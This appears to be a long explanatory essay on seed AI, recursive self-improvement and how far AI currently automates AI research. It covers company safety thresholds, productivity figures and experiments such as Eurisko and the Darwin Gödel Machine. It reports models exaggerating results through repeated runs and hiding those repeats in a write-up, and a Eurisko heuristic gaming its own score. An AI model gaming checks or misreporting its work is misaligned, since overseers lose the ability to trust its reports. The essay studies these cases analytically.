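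He thought, however, that an AI could surpass people at programming before it matched their general ability. Compilers already outperformed programmers at some low-level work because they are fast and never get bored. An AI with something like a sense organ for code might program better than people while remaining worse at most other things.

The scale is outdated in one respect. Yudkowsky imagined programmers writing an AI's components by hand, so understanding its code would mean understanding the AI. Most of what a modern language model can do depends on its weights, which nobody wrote and are very hard to interpret. A model may fully understand its own training code and still understand little about how its weights produce an answer.

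The last column is still useful because it separates how much work an AI does from how much progress it causes. An AI can do most of a company's coding and still be at stage 3 if nearly all the important ideas come from people.

### Rival definitions

Other definitions of seed AI, and of related milestones, weigh these questions differently. One of the narrowest requires an AGI that rewrites its own source code without human intervention. This excludes an AI that trains a much better successor but doesn't change its own code. It also fits language models poorly, because changing their source code is only one way to improve them, and often not the most important.

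AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, defines a seed AI as any AI with enough AI programming ability to start a process of recursive self-improvement that could reach superintelligence. Such an AI might not qualify as an AGI, since it could be good at programming but weak in other areas. But the definition depends on the outcome, and nobody can tell in advance whether the process could reach superintelligence. It also excludes an AI whose improvements were bound to run out at human level, whereas Yudkowsky's original use of the term allowed for a seed AI that gets stuck.

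In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who study AI takeoff, defined AI Systems for AI R&D Automation (ASARA) as systems that can substitute for any remote R&D worker at the leading AI companies. They suggested that ASARA would set off a runaway feedback loop, but did not make this part of the definition. A tester can therefore establish that ASARA exists before anyone knows whether it will set off such a loop.

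ASARA soon acquired a stricter definition. Cunningham also quotes a 2025 paper by Davidson and Tom Houlden, in which ASARA can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which gives 900 times as much thinking. Forecasts of when ASARA will arrive are comparable only if they use the same definition.

Favaro and Clark's definition also requires AI to do all the work, since the AI must design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. But the definition does not specify a speed. An AI that had only just reached adequacy might take ten years to build a successor that a company with human researchers could build in six months. It would meet the definition but hardly affect the pace of AI progress. "Full automation" could therefore mean anything from adequacy to supremacy, and those two milestones could be years apart.

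It is clearer to use "seed AI" broadly, including for systems that still need a lot of help, and to treat full automation of AI R&D as a later milestone. Otherwise there is no term for the period when AI contributes to its own improvement but can't yet do it alone.

### Recursion without a self-changing agent

"Self-improvement" suggests a single program that examines itself and decides to become smarter. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, such a program would need a model of itself and access to source code it can understand and rewrite, and it would have to conclude that its goal requires self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues argue from the mathematics of self-reference that complete, autonomous self-improvement may also require introspection, by which they mean a system's ability to simulate and evaluate its own operation.

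Drexler argued that the loop doesn't need such a program. AI progress comes from research and development (R&D), which consists of many tasks, such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none requires universal competence, so specialised AI tools can take them over one by one. Since the tools are products of AI R&D, better R&D leads to better tools, which speed up R&D further. Drexler reasoned that if people can automate any given set of tasks, they can eventually automate all of AI R&D. AI technology would then improve recursively even if no component ever changed itself.

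Drexler also thought automated R&D was a better way to build AI than relying on an agent that modifies itself. A developer can collect data from many copies of a system, train an upgrade centrally, test it, and release it. An agent that modifies itself in isolation gives up these advantages. Developers would also have weaker systems with useful AI development skills before anyone could build an agent able to redesign itself, and they would naturally use those systems for ordinary R&D first. Drexler therefore saw self-transforming agents as possible products of automated R&D, not as necessary parts of it.

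This part of Drexler's argument has held up well. Companies now use fairly general AI agents in R&D, which he considered unnecessary, but the agents mostly work on tools and future models instead of rewriting themselves as they run. The step from automating any given task to automating all of them is weaker, because it doesn't account for how long the last tasks will take, and a few slow, manual tasks could hold up everything else.

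If Drexler is right, a tester who examines programs one at a time could miss a seed AI, because a set of narrow tools, each fixed after release, might together form one. The requirement for introspection is also somewhat less important, because a tool that works on a successor can read the successor's code and training records from files, as a human engineer would.

However, a tester can draw the boundary too widely. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, so the computer industry, including its staff, has long been improving its own ability to improve. To avoid calling the whole industry a seed AI, the tester has to count only what the AI contributes.

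### Thresholds at AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a safety framework with thresholds for AI R&D, which they use to decide when a model needs stronger precautions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for "AI self-improvement". A model reaches the High threshold when its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical threshold when it can fully automate AI R&D, and OpenAI accepts either of two signs of this. One is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The other is a model that produces a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (about 4 weeks instead of 20), with that pace sustained for several months. If a model reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI would halt further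 development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

These thresholds may soon change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework. OpenAI was still applying it in September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, a separate category.

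Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, also gives two ways to cross its threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated R&D, and even greater acceleration seems likely to follow. Anthropic compares the new speed with the speed it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

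Doubling the speed of AI progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of AI grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the speed, it would grow about 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to double the speed, because progress also depends on other inputs, such as compute.

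Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" for machine learning R&D at the points where a model's R&D abilities could, without proper management, reduce society's overall ability to manage the risks of AI. To judge whether a model is near one of these levels, Google may use formal tests as well as evidence of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Google considers its own experience a reasonable guide to what a model can do because outsiders are unlikely to put significantly more effort into AI R&D than it does.

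OpenAI's threshold is higher than Anthropic's. A threefold speed-up from automation would probably pass Anthropic's threshold, but it would fall well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's. Neither threshold directly tests whether a system is a seed AI. A company could become five times as fast through one large improvement in its tools and then stay at that speed, without any further recursion. Anthropic's threshold comes closest to testing for recursion because it requires signs that the acceleration will continue. A system could also qualify as a seed AI long before it reached any of these thresholds.

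Who makes the judgement also matters. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 forum post, objects that OpenAI hasn't explained how a "superhuman" research scientist would differ from today's narrow superhuman systems. It adds that outside organisations helped evaluate the model GPT-5.5 for biological and cybersecurity risks, but not for self-improvement. The second objection seems more serious, because a company can let outsiders check its judgement even if it can't easily set an exact threshold for something nobody has seen.

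### A compiler and a coding agent

The table applies the four questions to an optimizing compiler and to a coding agent in two different jobs. An optimizing compiler translates a program into machine code and makes it run faster. Many compilers can compile themselves, which looks at first like self-improvement. A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, write code and run tests.

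| Question | Compiler compiling itself | Agent building an online shop | Agent working on its successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes? | The compiler's machine code | The shop's software | The successor's code, training process and weights |
| Who drives the change? | The programmers who wrote its rules | The customer and the agent | Researchers and agents together |
| Does it become better at further changes? | It works faster but finds the same changes | No | Yes, if the successor is better at AI R&D |
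| Could it continue without people? | No; it runs out of changes | No; the job ends with the shop | Perhaps for limited tasks |
| Is it a seed AI? | No | Not in this job | Yes, if the successor is better at AI R&D |

The compiler stops improving because its rules never change. Suppose compiling itself makes it run 20% faster, roughly the gain at which Turchin and Denkenberger say such optimisation levels off. When the faster version compiles the same source code, it applies the same rules and produces the same machine code, only sooner. Yudkowsky used optimising compilers to illustrate his first stage and did not count their improvements as self-improvements.

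Whether an agent counts as part of a seed AI depends on its task. An agent building a shop isn't improving any AI, but the same agent may be part of a seed AI when it works on its successor, even though its own weights stay fixed. A tester would have to confirm that the successor is better at AI R&D and that the agent contributed to the improvement rather than only implementing the researchers' ideas.

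*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's figure that its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. This figure measures work rather than progress, so it doesn't show that the agents have passed parity. If the researchers' one day includes nearly all the important decisions, the agents could still be at Yudkowsky's third stage. To judge parity, we would need to know how much OpenAI's progress would slow without the agents, and how much without the researchers.

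## Measuring how far today's AI improves itself

No company has published how much its progress would slow without its AI agents, so outsiders can't measure parity directly. The available figures cover separate steps of the loop. AI has to write usable code, the code has to help complete research, the research has to produce better models, and those models have to do more of the next round of work. A large gain at one step can shrink at the next. The share of code that AI writes is the easiest figure to collect but the least direct measure of the speed of AI progress.

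### Indicators of AI R&D automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. Four concern oversight, including one for how often AI systems try to sabotage real research. The other ten relate more directly to how much of the research AI does.

| Indicator | Possible sign of more automation | Weakness |
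|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI R&D | Scores rise | Real research has vaguer goals and longer projects |
| People, AI, and both together on the same tasks | AI does best alone | Results depend on the tasks and on how skilled the people are |
| Compute needed for a fixed level of performance | It falls faster each year | People may have found the savings |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | Estimates rise | People misjudge how much AI helps them |
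| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | AI helps choose research priorities | Staff may not notice or report its influence |
| How researchers spend their time | Less coding, more checking | The AI's work may still be poor |
| Number of researchers | It falls | A growing company may automate and hire at once |
| How the company uses its compute | More goes to running AI internally | Agents can use a lot of compute and achieve little |
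| Compute as a share of R&D spending | It rises | More expensive chips have the same effect |
| Actions AI may take without approval | The list grows | It depends on company policy as well as ability |

No single indicator tracks automation perfectly, so Chan and colleagues recommended combining them. For example, a rise in compute spending is stronger evidence of automation if researchers also spend less time writing code. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish some of these figures, including measures of productivity. But according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither company has proposed a level at which it would limit automation.

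### The share of code AI writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, June 2026) reports that Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledged that the eightfold increase was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

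The percentage can mislead in the same way. If people write as much code as before and it is now a fifth of the total, then total output has risen fivefold. If it is a tenth, output has risen tenfold. But Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in 2025 that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to generate code of very low value.

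Some of the extra work is useful but would never have been a priority. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the job for that long, so counting the fixes as four years saved would exaggerate the gain.

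Asking staff has its own problems. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, had criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

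### From more code to faster progress

Suppose a researcher spends half of each project writing code and the other half choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding eight times faster and nothing else changes, the project takes 1/2 × 1/8 + 1/2 = 9/16 of the original time. The researcher is therefore about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the speed would only double. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speed-up when a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster:

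overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Thomas Kwa, who works at METR but was giving his own opinion, argued that Anthropic's eightfold rise in code could reflect a much smaller gain in research. A commenter replied that if half the original work was not coding, and every project still needs that work in the same proportion, useful code output can at most double, however fast coding becomes. Most of the extra code in an eightfold rise would then not advance the research. Alternatively, code may partly replace other work, as when a researcher runs ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

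Code review has already become one such bottleneck at Anthropic, where human reviewers could not keep up as engineers produced more code. An automated reviewer now checks every proposed change, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

Progress also depends on compute. A researcher who can write eight times as many experiments gains much less if the available chips can run only twice as many.

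Experts disagree widely about how to convert staff productivity into overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the speed of progress through this channel would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough. A true fourfold gain would nearly double the speed of progress by Redwood's estimate but have a much smaller effect by Anthropic's. This is partly why Redwood doubts the fourfold estimate.

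### Research with little supervision

The share of research that AI completes by itself is closer to what the seed AI test asks about. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the proportion of R&D work its AI completed autonomously, with only high-level human supervision, had risen from 1% in March to 26% in August. The figures appear in Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

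This is a large change in five months, but the share depends on what counts as a piece of work. Suppose people complete 74 projects, as before, and AI adds 26 minor ones that nobody would otherwise have done. AI's share is then 26%, although it has replaced no human work. High-level supervision may also include the decisions that matter most, such as which problem to work on.

*Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published the same month, reports that the company's agents do "three days of work" for every human workday. This figure measures running time, 3.1 eight-hour days of it, so an agent that spends eight hours stuck on a bug counts as doing a full day of work. Until June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the researchers worked. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices.

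OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025. The company's compute grew significantly over that period, so the agents can't account for all of the increase.

The agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using a list of more than sixty AI R&D tasks from the research group Epoch AI. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of that output. This is only a rough guide to who makes the decisions, since an important decision may take one sentence to state and thousands of lines of code to carry out.

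OpenAI concluded that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

### Problems with a clear score

AI has had its best results in research where a computer can score each attempt. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes an early example, a Google DeepMind system of the same name. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further proposals. The system improved the training of the models it runs on by finding a way to make one of the operations used in training Gemini 23% faster, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

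The total saving is small because the operation accounts for only about a twentieth of the training time. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%. Faster training doesn't by itself make Gemini better at finding the next saving, although Google could use the spare compute to train a better model.

Newer models have made larger gains on a similar task. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. Anthropic warned that the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so a 52-fold gain is unlikely in real training. The comparison between models is more informative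 because they all worked on the same task.

Agents can also design whole series of experiments if the goal is fixed. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

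### Finding new ideas and choosing between them

Agents have done much worse when they had to find a new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model received 3,000 hours of GPU time, worth thousands of dollars, and had no internet access.

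On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the starting method, but it made training much slower. After Epoch adjusted for this, the figure fell to 15%, and even that gain seemed to come from copying existing methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, so that a lucky one would make a useless method look better. Both described this effect in their own reasoning. Sol left the repeats out of its write-up. A person therefore had to check everything, which reduces the time that automation saves.

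Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without crediting it, but neither model matched the original. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper's full text. So implementing the idea was difficult, as well as thinking of it. The test covers only one human invention, so results might differ for another.

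In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on whole research projects. They gave the agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments, and internet access. Those human researchers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

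The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and clearly rejected both. The agents proposed research directions much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out faults, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, working on one of the two questions with different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

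The sample is tiny, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Anonymous reviewing has problems too. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and found that about half of the papers it accepts would be rejected if the process were repeated.

Models have made more progress on smaller decisions, such as what to try next within a project. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher's choice was strong, the models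 won only about 20% of the time.

### Why the results differ

When an automatic test can score each attempt quickly and cheaply, an agent can try hundreds of ideas and keep the best, as AlphaEvolve does, without knowing in advance which will work. But someone choosing a research project may wait months to find out whether the choice was good, and even then experts may disagree.

Epoch's test is consistent with this explanation, even though the agents had a clear measure of success and still failed. The measure was less useful there because each attempt required training a model, so the agents could make far fewer attempts than in a simple speed test. The results also varied enough by chance that luck could look like progress.

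Training probably contributes too. Developers have improved models at mathematics and coding by having them make many attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This method is easy to apply when the model writes a program that either passes its tests or fails, and much harder when it decides which question to study.

The disagreement is therefore partly about how much AI progress depends on problems with clear scores. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the tests with unpublished papers, Kapoor and Narayanan expect agents to speed up progress on narrow goals such as efficiency, but not to cause a broad or explosive acceleration. Anthropic replies to this kind of objection that breakthrough ideas come years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. It says Claude does this work well, and that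 even if Claude never learned to choose good projects, each researcher could direct far more work than before. How much this helps depends on how quickly the models are improving.

### The overall speed of progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct outside evidence so far. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

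Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, or because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low.

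Progress can also speed up for reasons other than automation. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its own capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, but that other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

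METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but states that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The exact speedup matters because a doubling of speed is part of the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In August, Anthropic's public position was that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than double. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the risk report. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

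METR's estimate also covers problems with clear answers, the kind of task that AI handles best. Even if models are improving twice as fast on these problems, they may be improving more slowly at work without clear answers, such as choosing research projects.

### Current systems and the seed AI test

The first question in the test, what changes, is easy to answer. Agents at the leading companies work on the code and training of new models. In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, though Kirgis and colleagues noted that this claim does not appear in OpenAI's 81-page technical document.

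People and AI make these changes together. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, says that agents write and run code, carry out experiments and, in some projects, propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. This is roughly the third stage on Yudkowsky's scale for the share of the work that AI does.

The third question is whether the changes make AI better at producing further changes. For current systems, the answer is probably also yes. Anthropic's newer models improve the same training code much more than its older ones did, and earlier models helped build them. No company has published a direct comparison of old and new models at improving a frontier AI. Still, the evidence is strong enough to call the development operations at these companies early seed AIs in the broad sense.

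Current systems fail the fourth question because they could not continue the whole process without people at anywhere near the present speed. In June, METR (2026) judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI R&D. In September, Chan, Winter and colleagues wrote that productivity gains had not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, although newer systems were probably approaching it.

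METR's figures also allow a rough estimate of how far Anthropic is from parity. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI it would work at about 1.2 times its earlier pace. Losing its AI would therefore slow Anthropic by about 40%, or more at first, since staff have reorganised their work around it. Anthropic has reached parity only if losing all its people would slow it by less than that. The slowdown would probably be much greater, because its agents still choose projects poorly and need people to check their results.

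## Systems that are one, both or neither

The development operations at the leading AI companies are early seed AIs, but nobody has built a superintelligence. The two tests give four combinations, and real systems fall into only two of them, seed AI alone and neither. In the table, Eurisko, the Self-Taught Optimizer and the Darwin Gödel Machine are experimental programs that changed parts of themselves. The Gödel machine is a theoretical design.

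| | Not superintelligent | Superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| **Seed AI** | Real: Eurisko, the Self-Taught Optimizer, the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI companies' development operations. Hypothetical: a Gödel machine of modest ability | Hypothetical: a superintelligence that designs its own successors, such as Good's ultraintelligent machine |
| **Not a seed AI** | Real: a spam filter, an optimizing compiler, the chess engine Stockfish | Hypothetical: a superintelligence that never changes and has no part in AI research |

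The real seed AIs qualify only in the broad sense because they all depended heavily on people. Stockfish is in the bottom-left cell because it is superhuman in just one field.

### Eurisko

Lenat began planning Eurisko in 1976, after his earlier program AM had run out of discoveries. AM looked for mathematical concepts by making small changes to short pieces of code, using rules of thumb, or heuristics, to choose which changes to try. But it couldn't produce new heuristics for the new areas of mathematics it reached. Lenat (1983) described his solution in *EURISKO*. He stored heuristics in the same format as any other concept, so a heuristic that modified concepts could also modify other heuristics.

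In one case, Eurisko tried to generalise a successful heuristic by replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The new version came up for consideration more often but was no more useful. Eurisko deleted it and created several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against making that replacement in a heuristic's conditions. This is a small example of a program getting better at improving itself.

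Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game, the Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand and supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko simulated battles, compared the winning and losing fleets, and turned the differences into design rules. After many battles it arrived at a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with small weapons. The fleet won the 1981 national tournament, although nobody on the project had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules, and a very different Eurisko fleet won in 1982. According to LessWrong, the organisers then told Lenat that they would cancel the tournament if he entered again.

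Many of the winning ideas exploited loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko gave ships that needed 99 people a crew of 101. The first hit then left them with 100, which was still enough.

Eurisko used 1,300 hours of computer time on the game. About every 12 hours, Lenat deleted the heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%.

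Eurisko's self-improvement was less successful than its fleets. In mathematics, it produced 200 interesting concepts in 500 hours of running, including 11 useful heuristics, but no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Its changes to the code that controlled its own operation always caused bugs. One new heuristic earned nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. Lenat had to prevent the program from altering a small part of its code.

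Lenat traced many of the difficulties to how the program stored its knowledge. A random change to two lines of code often produces something meaningful, but a random change to a page of code almost never does. He split the heuristics into many small labelled parts, which reduced the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and useful new heuristics became much more common. But each new field needed new kinds of parts, and people had to enter many concepts and starting heuristics for it by hand.

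The computer scientist Ken Haase partly rebuilt AM and Eurisko at MIT and came to a more general explanation. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), he argued that a discovery program stalls unless it can build further concepts from its new ones. One of AM's rules had derived something like the concept of number from lists of the same length, but the result was in a form that the rule could not process, so AM used the rule only once.

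### The Gödel machine

Eurisko had no reliable way of checking whether a change to itself was an improvement. The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, would check its changes by mathematical proof. While one part of the program works on its task, another part searches for a proof that some rewrite of the program would increase its expected success. When it finds a proof, the machine makes the rewrite. It can rewrite any part of its code, including the part that searches for proofs, so its method of improvement can improve too.

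The design has no scores because the proofs it requires can't be produced in practice. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool might help or confuse the agent, depending on its language model's training and the task, and no one knows how to prove which. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, adds that searching through all possible programs would eventually find a better one if one existed, but would take far too much computation.

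A working Gödel machine could therefore start with modest abilities and stay as it was because it found no improvement it could prove. The design guarantees only that any change the machine makes to itself will be for the better by its own measure of success.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models made it practical to test changes instead of proving they would help. The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2024, starts with a short program called an improver. The improver prompts a language model for better versions of another program and keeps the highest-scoring one. It then does the same to its own code. An improver's score depends on the quality of the programs it produces, so a higher score means it has become better at improving programs, at least on the test problems.

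The language model itself never changes, so the improver can only find better ways to use it. Jenny Zhang and colleagues point out that the test problems may not require the skills needed for self-improvement, and that a system that keeps only immediate gains can get stuck at a version that no small change will improve.

Their own program, the Darwin Gödel Machine, keeps an archive of earlier versions to avoid getting stuck. It starts with one coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round then has four steps:

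1. The program picks an agent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent examines the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a coding test, and joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

An agent can stay in the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, because it may lead to something better later.

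The experiment ran for 80 rounds. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features included better editing tools, ways of handling long inputs, and a form of peer review. The language models stayed fixed, so all the gains came from changes to the software around them.

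In a control experiment, the original agent made every modification, so the improver stayed the same while the agents it modified could still improve. This version did worse than the full system, which is better evidence than higher scores alone that the agents had become better at making further improvements.

The first agent in this experiment could solve only a fifth of the SWE-bench problems. That also counts against an objection Yampolskiy reports, that a machine would need superhuman ability to start improving itself recursively. If the objection were true, the top-left cell of the table would be empty. People did set up the loop, though, as Yudkowsky expected them to do for a young seed AI.

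The experiment stopped after a set number of rounds, so it doesn't show where the gains would have run out. But the design had some limits. Retraining the language model would have taken too much compute, so Jenny Zhang and colleagues left it for future work. The program could not change the rules for choosing agents from the archive, and it relied on tests that people had written. A fixed test also stops being useful once agents can solve every task in it.

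### Successors in 2026

Some newer systems remove one or more of these limits. The Darwin Gödel Machine works because modifying a coding agent is itself a coding task. An agent that became better at translation, for example, would not necessarily become better at modifying itself. *Hyperagents* (2026) addresses this by putting the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the modifications in one program that can rewrite both. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a paper on a related system, attributes gains across several fields to this approach.

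Other successors change how the system evaluates its versions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent partly by how productive its whole line of descendants is. An agent with a mediocre score but excellent descendants can therefore be a better choice than the current top scorer. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the evaluators develop along with the agents, so the standard of success is not completely fixed.

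Jiang Zhang and colleagues place nearly all current language models at the weak level of self-improvement and found that most self-improvement loops level off quickly. One reason is that language models judge their own reasoning poorly without outside feedback, and revising an answer often makes it worse. Another is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually produce less varied output. AI companies can reduce both problems by using outside tests, human judgement and new data, but the loop then depends more on people.

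El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, went further and claimed that the gains in every experiment were modest and levelled off after one or two cycles. That is hard to reconcile with the Darwin Gödel Machine, which more than doubled both of its scores. But its 80 new agents formed a branching tree, so the longest line of descent was probably much shorter than 80 generations. El Louadi's claim that no system had shown sustained, open-ended improvement without people is better supported.

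### Superhuman but fixed

A given release of Stockfish will play no better after a million games. Its programmers may produce a stronger version, but the engine doesn't design it. A system can therefore perform at a high level in one field without improving itself.

A superintelligent model's weights could be frozen in the same way, but that would not be enough to keep it out of the seed AI category, because it could still help design its successor. To keep it in the bottom-right cell, its owners would have to exclude it from AI research altogether, even as an adviser.

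Whether a superintelligence is improving itself now is separate from how it came to exist. People could in principle create one in several ways without recursive self-improvement:

- **Human research.** People could invent every new method themselves. In its pure form this route is already out of date, because AI now does part of the research.
- **Scaling.** People could keep the same training method and use much more compute. Yampolskiy doesn't count added hardware as recursive improvement, because a system with more memory is not thereby better at improving itself. It would have to invent a better kind of memory.
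- **Brain emulation.** People could create a speed superintelligence by running a software copy of a human brain fast enough, without improving on the brain's design or necessarily understanding it.

Any of these systems could become a seed AI later. A fast copy of an AI researcher's brain, for example, could go straight back to work on AI.

### Turchin and Denkenberger's estimate

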